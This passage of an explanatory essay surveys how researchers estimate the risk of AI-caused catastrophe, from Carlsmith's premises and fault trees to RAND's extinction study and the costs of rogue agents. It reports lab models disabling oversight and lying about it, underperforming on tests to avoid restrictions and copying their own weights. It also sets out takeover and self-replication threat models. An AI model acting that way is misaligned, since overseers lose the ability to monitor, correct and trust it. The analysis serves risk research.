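| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
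| 5 and 6. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered, and that is an existential catastrophe | About 37% together, implied by his total | About 5% |

Premise 4, that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage, illustrates the conditional reasoning. If premises 2 and 3 are true, developers are probably building systems that would seek power, and some people will be tempted to use them anyway. Carlsmith says this raises the probability of premise 4, which might sound far-fetched on its own, by a lot. He still gives a 35% chance that the premise is false, mainly because smaller incidents might have prompted a response by then and companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent failures on this scale.

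He also tried to guard against the biases of a many-step estimate. He wrote versions of the argument with fewer premises, and versions with premises that described things going well, and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across them. He treats the 5% as a lower bound, even for this type of catastrophe, because it could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives to build it were weak.

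In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, roughly doubling it. Small increases in all the probabilities can double the total. Multiplying each of the five in the table by 1.15, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, is enough. The total is therefore much less stable than the probabilities that go into it, and Carlsmith called it "highly-unstable".

The total also changes as premises come true. For anyone convinced that premises 1 and 2 hold, it becomes Carlsmith's original 5% divided by 52%, his combined probability for those two premises, or about 10%. The later figures may also change depending on how those premises came true, as Silver's case suggests. Premise 3 would become less likely if developers had built such systems and found them easy to control, and more likely if they had already had several narrow escapes.

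Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, reached a very different result in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He used three conditions, which multiplied to 77%, and thought this was a bit too low, partly because he had probably not allowed enough for the multiple-stage fallacy. The number of steps explains part of the gap. Carlsmith's 5% over six premises corresponds to an average of 61% each, and three premises at 61% would give 22%. Reaching 77% with three premises takes an average of 92%. The comparison is rough because the two men divided the problem differently, but it fits with Soares's judgement that a gap this wide must reflect real disagreement about AI.

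### Putting the alternatives in

Carlsmith's argument is a single chain, whereas the fault tree by Barrett and Baum has many alternatives below the six necessary conditions at the top. One way to build the self-improving AI they consider is to copy a human brain in software, which requires scanning the brain, turning the scan into a digital map, and then running a simulation from it. Another is to design something new, for which they list four options, any one of which would be enough. Having many possible ways to fail can also make failure likely. For each approach to giving the AI safe goals, Barrett and Baum list five kinds of failure, including a mistaken theory, a coding error and interference by an adversary, each of which could happen before or during the AI's self-improvement. Any one of these ten failures would defeat that approach. If they were independent and each had only a 7%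 chance, the approach would fail about half the time.

Whether a scenario requires all of several failures (AND) or just one of them (OR) can matter more than any of the individual probabilities. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but in their next sentence they require both failures. If each failure had a 10% chance and the two were independent, the chance that containment fails would be 19% with OR and 1% with AND. AND fits their definition of containment better, since it covers any measure that stops the AI from gaining a decisive advantage, so one working measure should be enough.

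The model also includes some shared causes. It combines the fault tree with an *influence diagram*, in which arrows run from a decision to the events it affects. For example, arrows run from boards that review risky research to several ways of building the AI and to whether its makers use containment at all. An effective board would lower the chance of passing each of these obstacles. Timing also links the branches, but it can make one obstacle harder to pass and another easier. Barrett and Baum note that if developers build the AI early, its self-improvement may be slower and easier to contain, but they will also have had less time to work out how to make its goals safe.

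Some conditions may barely lower the overall probability once the earlier ones hold. The tree's last condition is that nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals. Barrett and Baum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive advantage over humanity. If he is right, this condition is almost certain to hold once containment has failed, and an analyst who gave it a cautious 50% would wrongly halve the final estimate.

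In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) thinks most discussion of AI catastrophe has followed one story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its makers and takes over the world. Critics rightly object that this story requires many specific details, but Sotala replies that most of them have substitutes. The AI might not need to be superintelligent if it is good enough at one dangerous thing, such as cyberwarfare or manipulating people. It might not need to escape, because its makers could release it for profit, out of moral conviction or in desperation. Or it could stay confined while a company followed all its advice because nobody wanted to risk their job by disagreeing. There might also be several such AIs, and they might not aim to take over the world.

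In one of Sotala's examples, many AIs with goals that conflict with ours each fear that a more capable rival will act first. They turn against people early, despite poor odds, because waiting would make their odds worse. Early attempts are each less likely to succeed than patient ones, but there are more of them. Some do catastrophic damage (for Sotala, at least ten million deaths) before people contain them. In a tree limited to complete takeovers, all of these attempts would count as failures.

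Sotala's summary sorts the alternatives under five headings. Taking only the broadest options under each, and treating the AI's threshold for turning on people as either low or high, gives 96 combinations. Many of these share a requirement, such as an AI with goals that conflict with ours, and would all become much less likely if that requirement failed, so it would be a mistake to combine their chances as if they were independent. Giving each a 1% chance and assuming independence would yield about a 62% chance that at least one occurs, mostly because the list is long. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. Sotala attaches no probabilities to his combinations, and his list is better evidence that removing one detail from the usual story leaves other ways to reach a catastrophe than of how likely any of them are.

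### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with the ways humanity might avoid destruction. They describe four:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
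- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one of these is enough for survival, so destruction requires all four to fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. They argue that this puts more of the burden of proof on optimists, who must not only criticise stories about humanity's destruction but also explain how it survives.

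Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chance that the first protection fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of the four protections has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets one in 10,000, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets 66%. A ninefold difference in the estimate for each protection therefore changes the result more than six thousandfold. Their highest figure, 81%, comes from giving each protection only a 5% chance. They think strong optimism is unwarranted and the risk is at least 5%. For example, someone who is 80% confident that one of the plateaus will hold must also believe that alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of working to keep the risk below 5%.

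Starting from survival changes who has to defend the numbers, but the calculation has the same form as Silver's. A reader who gives each of the four protections 50% out of habit gets a 6.25% chance that all of them fail. Adding a fifth at 50% would halve that figure, even if the fifth protection wasn't real. Leaving out a real protection would make the danger look greater than it is. Cappelen and colleagues allow for such omissions and suggest adding a category for other survival stories.

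A shared cause can also make several protections fail together. Suppose there are four protections and each fails 10% of the time on average. Multiplying the averages gives a one in 10,000 chance that all four fail. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of an intense race between companies or countries, in which nobody agrees to a ban and everyone cuts back on testing and monitoring, and that each protection fails 70% of the time during such a race. To keep the average at 10%, each must fail about 3% of the time when there is no race. The chance that all four fail is then about 2.4%, or one in 42. The one in 10,000 figure is correct only if each protection's 90% chance of working already allows for whatever made the earlier ones fail.

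One protection can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is one of the most likely causes of a ban on dangerous research. Good oversight might prevent the accident and therefore the ban, leaving humanity to face a more powerful AI later. Improving one protection may therefore reduce the total risk by less than simple multiplication suggests. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since accidents would do harm and might not lead to a ban.

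Carlsmith's 5% and the 6.25% from four even chances look similar, but they answer different questions:

| | Structure | Endpoint | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Six premises, all required | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |
| Barrett and Baum | Six conditions, all required, with alternatives below them | Major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI | None given |
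| Sotala | Alternatives that combine into many scenarios | From ten million deaths to the end of human control | None given |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Four protections, all of which must fail | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years | 0.01% to 81%, depending on the inputs |

Carlsmith's figure covers one cause of catastrophe over about fifty years, while the survival stories cover any way AI might destroy humanity over a few thousand years. Someone could therefore consistently accept 5% for the first and a much higher figure for the second.

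### Doing the calculation

In the museum theft, suppose an analyst gives the gang a 60% chance of raising the money, a 30% chance of finding a guard who will reveal when the gallery is empty, and a 10% chance of getting tools to cut open the display case. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%.

The 30% covers gangs with and without money for a bribe, but the calculation should use the chance for a gang that has the money. If that chance is 45%, the total rises to 2.7%. For each later step, the analyst should write down what probably explains the gang's success so far, then estimate the chance of passing that step as if the explanation were true.

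The next step is to add alternative routes. A guard who has already taken one bribe might lend his key 80% of the time. If the key and the tools are independent at this point, the chance that the gang can open the case is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 82%. The total is now 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.82, or about 22%, twelve times the first answer. Most of the increase comes from adding the key, so an analyst should look for missing routes before refining the numbers. The tree also needs a branch for routes that nobody has thought of, with a probability small enough to defend. Kaufman found that the "other" categories in his first cryonics estimate added up to a 75% chance of failure.

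The last check is to divide the steps differently. Suppose the analyst splits the guard's help into three parts: finding a guard with debts, approaching him without being reported, and agreeing on a price. If the analyst gives each part the 45% originally assigned to the whole step, the overall chance falls from 22% to about 4.5%. The parts would have to average about 77% to match the original estimate. The analyst should ask whether the evidence better supports 45% or 77% for each part, perhaps by looking at how often guards have reported attempted bribes. If no evidence can settle it, the estimate is a range from 4.5% to 22%, and most of the uncertainty is about the guard.

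## What would have to be in place for AI to cause extinction or escape human control?

According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), most discussion of AI and human extinction concerns either weapons of mass destruction made with AI's help or an AI system that escapes human control. Several researchers have recently listed what such outcomes would require. They mostly leave out probabilities, which avoids multiplying guesses. Their lists differ widely, partly because they assess different outcomes.

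### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer describes their approach in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, but the team doubted that such figures were much use to policymakers. They instead tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

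The team counted only the death of every human as extinction. They studied whether an AI could cause this through nuclear war, pathogens or *geoengineering* (deliberately changing the climate on a large scale), but not whether it would want to.

The team dismissed only one route to extinction, nuclear war. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI could launch them all, the team concluded, the explosions, fallout and cooling would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to hit every place people live or to contaminate all the world's farmland. Fires in the places with the most fuel would still produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

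The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes a RAND report that lists three ways AI could bring about a nuclear war. A government could build AI into its launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI could gain unauthorised control of the systems involved. The RAND team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. It based that conclusion on the number of warheads and the spread of the human population, so the same conclusion would apply to a human attacker.

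The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and the team thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Extinction would therefore require that fewer than about one person in a million survive. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to this, and that an AI could help it spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle would come later, when the remaining communities had isolated themselves and the AI had to reach them after most of the people who maintain power stations and data centres had died. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

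On geoengineering, the team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, even if AI made it worse, because people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual output of plastic, would leave nowhere for people to live. The report calls this a true extinction threat that could falsify the hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute. Anyone attempting it would have to produce the gases on an enormous scale without international monitors noticing.

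The hypothesis was therefore only narrowly upheld against refutation, partly because the word "conclusively" meant that a scenario the team could not rule out was not enough to refute it. No result from three scenarios could have proved it either, since a fourth might always be worse.

The three scenarios could also happen together. Vermeer and his colleagues accept that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill nearly everyone. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. So even if some people would survive each attack alone, that is weak evidence that anyone would survive all of them.

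### Four requirements, and whether they are necessary

From the three scenarios, the team drew up a list of four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

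The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. Vermeer still thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The objective is the easiest of these to question. A person who wanted to end humanity could supply it, and would then need AI only as a tool. The team argued that geoengineering on this scale could not happen unintentionally, because it would require hiding the work from human observers. That rules out an accident, but not a side effect. A factory owner who hides pollution from inspectors knows he is poisoning the river, even though that is not his aim. An AI might likewise conceal a dangerous industrial process because people would stop it if they knew. In that case, the AI's goals would only have to give too little weight to human survival, which is an easier precondition to meet than having extinction as a goal.

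The last requirement is harder to avoid, because today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. In the pathogen scenario, an AI would have to pursue isolated communities after society had collapsed, and the team thought the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. To keep going, the AI would need robots that could do most kinds of physical work, or human accomplices who stayed alive and loyal almost to the end.

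Vermeer opposed halting AI development as a precaution, because that would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommended fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance, and research on AI safety. The first three measures make extinction physically harder to cause, so they would also help against a human attacker and do not depend on predicting an AI's goals.

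### An AI with no deadline

In RAND's scenarios, an AI must kill people while they are still free to resist. Critics replied that an AI would be more likely to take control first, and that conquerors rarely have to kill many people to do so. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that had taken control could then cause extinction by any means, over centuries if necessary.

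The example understates the force needed, since the German army had already broken through the main Dutch defences. But the objection does remove much of RAND's list. An AI in control would have little need to hide, and would already run factories and other physical systems. It could order people to build the robots that would later replace them. Isolated communities might outlast a pandemic, but they would be much more vulnerable to an opponent that could search for them for two hundred years. The AI would still need the objective and, by the end, the ability to do without people.

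RAND's team had asked a narrower question, so the possibility that an AI might begin by taking power does not refute its finding about how hard it is to kill everyone directly. Taking power also has preconditions. The critics suggested that an AI could manipulate the media, or steal money and hire people, but they acknowledged that this was speculative and did not examine how likely each step was to work.

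*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025), a separate RAND study, reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise was about how a government should respond and prepare, so it took the attack as given.

The critics also saw no reason for a highly intelligent AI to limit itself to the three methods RAND considered. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues about AI, much as Allison did about nuclear terrorism, that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. But some of RAND's obstacles would also apply to unknown methods. Any method would have to reach people who are scattered across the planet and, after the first deaths, trying to avoid it.

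### What it would take to escape control

If taking control is the easier first step, its preconditions matter more than those of extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by a large international group of experts, names three preconditions for a loss of control that would be impossible or extremely costly to reverse. The systems need sufficient capabilities, they need a tendency to use those capabilities in harmful ways (a *propensity*), and people have to deploy them where the systems have the access and opportunity to do harm.

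The review, published in February 2026, names seven relevant capabilities:

- *agentic capabilities*: acting independently, making and carrying out plans, and using tools;
- *deception*: systematically causing people to believe false things;
- *theory of mind*: inferring what people believe and want, and predicting how they will reason;
- *situational awareness*: using information about itself and its circumstances, including whether it is in a test;
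- *oversight evasion*: getting around or disabling the systems that monitor it;
- *persuasion*: convincing people to do or believe something;
- *autonomous replication and adaptation*: creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself.

The seven conditions are not all necessary, and experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and at what level. A system that was very good at evading oversight might need little ability to persuade people, while a persuasive system might convince someone to switch the oversight off.

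According to the review, AI systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In laboratory tests, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions. One model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own code and *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

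These results come from artificial situations, some of which practically invited the behaviour, so they are stronger evidence that models can do such things than that they would in ordinary use. The models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Agents lost track of their progress on long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected problems. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers online, a key step in spreading without help. According to the review, loss of control would require a system to combine several capabilities over a long period in the real world, which was beyond the systems of the time.

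That judgement depends on when it was made. The review illustrates the obstacles to replication with test results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. It also reports that the length of tasks agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have more than doubled again between February and October 2026. The finding that agents fail on long tasks is therefore one of the first an analyst should check against newer models. Such checks are becoming harder because models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

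An AI might have a harmful propensity because somebody instructed it to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe AI should be free of that control. The more common concern is *misalignment*, a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intended. Developers may reward the wrong behavior, or the system may learn an unintended goal even when the rewards are correct. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Nobody knows whether small failures like this foreshadow larger ones.

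People have the most direct control over the third factor. A company can decide whether an AI works on a power grid or a shopping list, whether it can reach the internet, and whether it may spend money or run programs without approval. Restricting these permissions can block a pathway without improving the AI itself. But the same permissions make the AI useful, so companies have reasons to grant them.

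Some experts consider loss of control implausible, either because AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The first claim holds only if the growth in AI capabilities stops short of that level, and each new model tests it. The second depends on monitoring continuing to work as systems get better at recognising and evading it. Loss of control could still be unlikely even if both claims are false, because a capable system might have no tendency to misuse its abilities.

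### Six conditions that are not a checklist

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider how an AI acting largely on its own could contribute to an existential catastrophe. They describe five properties of the AI and its deployment, and add weak safeguards as a sixth condition.

*Capability* is what the system can do, and *autonomy* is how far it can choose and carry out actions without approval. *Access* is the means it has to influence events, which may be software tools or people who act on its advice. *Persistence* is how long its activity continues. A system can persist without any wish to survive, for example because an organisation has come to depend on it and keeps it running. *Strategic competence* is the ability to anticipate how people and other systems will respond, and to change plans when they do.

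Judging capability, access and autonomy separately prevents some common mistakes. A high score on a science test is evidence of an AI system's capability, but not of its access. Autonomy doesn't prove competence either, because a company may give broad freedom to an agent that performs badly on long tasks.

Sienicki and Sienicki say the six conditions are not a universal checklist. A system with little autonomy could help a malicious user, and a system without persistence could do lasting damage in a single brief action. They do not say how much each condition matters or how to combine them into a probability. Their list is therefore less decisive than RAND's, which offers four grounds for declaring a scenario impossible. It is also less likely to reassure analysts falsely when an AI fails to meet one of the conditions.

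### Would an AI in control destroy people?

The AI that the critics describe, which has no deadline, is able to cause extinction, so whether it would do so depends largely on its motive. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) examines that motive with models that economists developed to study bandits and dictators. He assumes a superintelligent AI that wants resources and gives human welfare no weight. In his example, the AI wants zinc that people own, and it can either trade for it or steal it.

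For the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, Thompson argues that three conditions must hold at once:

- people cannot credibly punish it;
- people have no way to leave;
- it is *myopic*, meaning that it gives little weight to the future.

If people can punish theft, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, an AI does better by trading than by stealing. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can take their work to a less greedy AI, so it has a reason to take less. If there is only one AI and nobody can leave, it resembles a dictator with a secure hold on a country. A patient dictator taxes people rather than taking everything they have, because people who lose everything stop producing.

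Thompson expresses the last case as an inequality. The AI prefers taxing to taking everything if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets by taking everything now, s is what it gets in each later period if it does so, and T is what it gets in every period from taxing people instead. δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values the next period compared with this one. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI will tax people if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be well above such a threshold, because software with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

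He finds that people have some protection even when the AI has only one opportunity to steal. They could produce just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing worth taking. A sufficiently patient AI would then pay them in advance to produce more, and a less patient one would ignore them.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that people produce something the AI wants and could not get more easily without them. Suppose the AI could run the mines itself, so that after taking everything it gets 50 in each later period instead of 10. That is more than the 40 it would get from taxes, so it would take everything however patient it was. Thompson replies that even an AI that is better than people at mining might prefer to use its computing power for more valuable work and leave the mining to them. This shows that human labour could still be worth something to the AI, but not that it would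 be worth more than the land and energy that people use. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is unclear what they would pay with.

Thompson's argument and RAND's fourth requirement are connected. An AI that needs people to maintain it cannot kill them all, and it also has a strong reason to keep them productive. Once robots can do the maintenance, the AI becomes able to kill everyone and has much less reason not to. An analyst who estimated the two probabilities separately and multiplied them could therefore underestimate the likelihood of extinction.

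Some researchers, including Carlsmith, have suggested that "myopic" AIs, those with short-term goals, would be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that building them this way could backfire, because an impatient AI has more reason to plunder. Both could be right, since a myopic AI may be less likely to gain control but more destructive if it did.

### What the lists have in common

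The table groups the items on the four lists by the kind of precondition they describe.

| | RAND | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Sienicki and Sienicki | Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Objective of causing extinction | Harmful propensity | Misalignment, treated separately from the six | Myopia |
| Operating without help | Survival without human maintainers | Agentic capabilities, replication | Capability, autonomy, persistence | Assumed |
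| Reach into the world | Control of key physical systems | Deployment with access and permissions | Access | Assumed |
| Handling people | Persuasion, deception, concealment | Deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion | Strategic competence | Assumed |
| Failure of defences | Not a separate item | Partly covered by deployment | Weak safeguards | No credible punishment, no exit |

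Every list of preconditions that does not simply assume a very powerful AI includes these three: the AI must be able to keep operating without its developers' help, affect the world outside its own computers, and deal with people who might stop it. This agreement is only modest evidence that these are the right preconditions, because the lists draw on much of the same literature. Dealing with people also covers very different abilities. Deceiving one supervisor is a smaller task than winning the cooperation of thousands of people, and evidence about persuasion in conversation may apply to one but not the other.

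The analyses treat motive differently. RAND's requirement is the most demanding, because the AI must aim at human extinction and very few conceivable goals include that. A harmful propensity is a much broader requirement, and could include an AI that resists shutdown only because it has an unfinished task. Thompson assumes the AI is indifferent to people and leaves open how patient it is. The claim that an AI would never hate humanity is therefore a serious objection to RAND's first requirement but hardly one to the other views of motive.

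### How the endpoint changes the list

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from analysts considering different outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki separate extinction from two other permanent outcomes, and each of the three needs its own evidence. The table also includes the lower threshold in California's law for comparison.

| Endpoint | What a scenario has to include | What it can leave out |
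|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths | One serious failure or successful attack | An AI with goals of its own, and any lasting loss of control |
| Irreversible collapse of civilisation | A reason why the survivors could never rebuild enough | A means of reaching every survivor |
| Permanent disempowerment | Loss of human influence, and of every realistic way to regain it | Mass deaths |
| Extinction | A means of killing everyone, including isolated groups | Nothing obvious for a direct attack, while an AI already in control needs less secrecy |

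A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would fail RAND's test for extinction, even though it killed more than 8 billion people. Whether it counted as irreversible collapse would depend on what the survivors could rebuild. In Thompson's more hopeful cases, people survive, but an AI might tax them for ever or keep them as well-fed slaves. If they could never regain any influence, Sienicki and Sienicki would still class the outcome as existential. Two of Thompson's three conditions, the absence of punishment and of any exit, already describe people who have largely lost control. The third mainly affects how badly the AI treats them afterwards.

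Permanence is a precondition too, and one that is easy to overlook. Evidence that AI could disable a country's institutions says little about whether people could restore them in fifty years. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore split the total probability into two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given a catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

"No recovery" here means reaching at least one of the three permanent endpoints. The second part covers outcomes such as gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki give no figures, but an invented example shows why the split matters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, the chance of no recovery from it is 2%, and the chance of an existential outcome without any catastrophe is 1%. The first part is then 0.2% and the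 total is 1.2%. Halving the chance of a catastrophe would lower the total only to 1.1%, because most of the risk would come from outcomes that involve no attack.

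## How far does lack of money hold back an AI or a small group?

Lack of money hinders a group of people differently from an AI acting alone. A group planning an attack can exist without AI, so the analyst asks how much AI lowers the cost of the plot. An AI agent that has left its developer's computers stops working as soon as it loses the chips it runs on. It must keep earning, stealing or receiving money to rent them, or find computing power it does not have to pay for. An agent still running inside the company that built it does not face this obstacle, because the company pays for the chips.

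### What AI makes cheaper for people

AI mostly replaces skilled labour. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two groups of non-experts who wrote instructions for a biology laboratory procedure. The group using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as the group using only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. AI models could also write such instructions in seconds, while an expert would need several hours.

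These savings are on advice, and somebody still has to carry out the instructions. Equipment, materials and premises cost the same whoever gives the advice. Beginners would still have to buy materials, but good advice might reduce how much they waste, since the institute found the best models up to 90% better than human experts at helping people work out why an experiment had gone wrong.

Suppose a plot costs $1 million, of which $400,000 pays for experts. If AI does 90% of their work for almost nothing, the total falls to about $640,000. Even if AI did all of it, the plot would still cost at least $600,000. AI therefore saves the most on plots that are mostly skilled work, such as a cyberattack, and the least on those that depend on expensive objects or bribes. Technical advice does not lower the price of a bribe, and Mueller thought bribes could easily cost a nuclear plot $100 million.

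Cheaper labour can also let a group work with fewer experts, which leaves fewer people who might report it, and a budget doesn't show this benefit. Having enough money doesn't guarantee success. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, was rich but failed to kill as many people as it wanted.

### What a copy costs to run

Cloud companies usually rent out AI processors by the hour, and Nvidia's H100 is a common one. Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour and one copy of a model needs eight of them. Running that copy for a year (8,760 hours) costs 8 × 8,760 × $2, or about $140,000. At the same price, 10,000 processors, enough for 1,250 copies, cost about $175 million a year.

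By the autumn of 2026, $2 an hour was too low an estimate for renting an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) takes its mid-October figure of $2.74 from an index of actual transactions, and gives a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. Newer chips cost more but also do more work in an hour. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* puts Nvidia's B300 at $7.19 an hour in November.

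The number of processors can matter more than the price of each. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested several *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Some needed only one A100, an older Nvidia chip, while the largest needed two H100s. The most capable models may need much more hardware.

| Hardware | Price per hour | Cost per year |
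|---|---|---|
| One A100 (small open-weight model) | $1–2 | $8,800–17,500 |
| Two H100s (larger open-weight model) | $5–8 | $44,000–70,000 |
| Eight H100s at $2 each | $16 | $140,000 |
| Eight H100s at $2.74 each | $22 | $192,000 |
| Eight B300s at $7.19 each | $58 | $504,000 |
| 10,000 H100s at $2 each | $20,000 | $175 million |
| 10,000 H100s at $2.74 each | $27,400 | $240 million |

The cost per agent may be lower than the table suggests, because one copy of a model can handle many requests at once and so run several agents.

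Rental prices for AI chips have both fallen and risen. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the average price of an H100 falls from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then barely changes until March 2026. The hourly price of a B300 rose from $4.55 to $7.72 in the year to October 2026. Having the money may not be enough, since SemiAnalysis lists H100s without a long contract as sold out from February to April 2026.

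Better models can offset higher prices. In tests by Air and colleagues, a newer model running on one A100 did at least as well as an older model that was more than four times its size and needed two H100s. An agent might therefore do the same work for about a quarter of the cost.

### The condition for paying its own way

Air and colleagues credit METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, with introducing the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. It treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels on the way to an agent that can support itself indefinitely:

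1. The agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a person pays for it and can easily shut it down.
2. It controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs, but it still depends on one computer or account.
3. It can start copies of itself elsewhere, so shutting down one computer no longer stops it.
4. It can also change its own methods and code when conditions change.

To reach level 2, the agent has to break even:

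expected revenue ≥ running the model + outside tools + renting computers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

If computing is by far its largest cost, an agent can cover its costs roughly when it earns more per hour than it spends on computing. An agent running on eight H100s at $2 an hour each has to earn more than $16 an hour.

Level 3 adds a second condition, that the agent starts new copies faster than people shut them down. The two conditions are connected because the profit from one copy pays for the next. Suppose the agent earns $20 an hour, keeps $4 after renting computing power, and must save 30 days' rent ($11,520) before it can start another copy. Saving that much takes 120 days, so the number of copies grows only if the average copy survives longer than that. If the agent earned $40 an hour, its profit would be $24 an hour and it could start a new copy every 20 days,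 six times as often.

By the same arithmetic, an agent with a narrow margin is fragile. If each processor cost $2.74 an hour, the agent earning $20 an hour would spend about $22 an hour on computing and run out of money even if no one tried to stop it.

### What agents have earned

Qu and colleagues acknowledge little evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which agents attempted freelance projects such as animation, game development and architectural design. Even leading agents reportedly completed only about 2.5% of the projects.

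If each project paid $500, an agent with that success rate would earn an average of $12.50 per attempt. At $16 an hour for computing, it would break even only if an attempt took less than 47 minutes. Clients might also stop hiring an agent that failed 39 times out of 40. At a 25% success rate, however, the agent could spend almost eight hours on each attempt and still break even. The score dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence of what newer agents could earn. Repeating the test with them would provide the best evidence.

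Agents have earned some money from narrower work. One developer reported that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That averages $1.19 an hour, which might cover the cheapest setup in the table but is far below $16 an hour. Other agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, but Qu and colleagues write that most of these agents depend on a single source of income, typically issuing a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke. A rise in a coin's price can make an agent rich, but it does not show that the agent could earn a steady income.

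None of these cases shows how much profit an agent can make. Qu and colleagues complain that existing tests rarely measure revenue and costs together. An agent might complete a task and still lose money because it used so much computing power.

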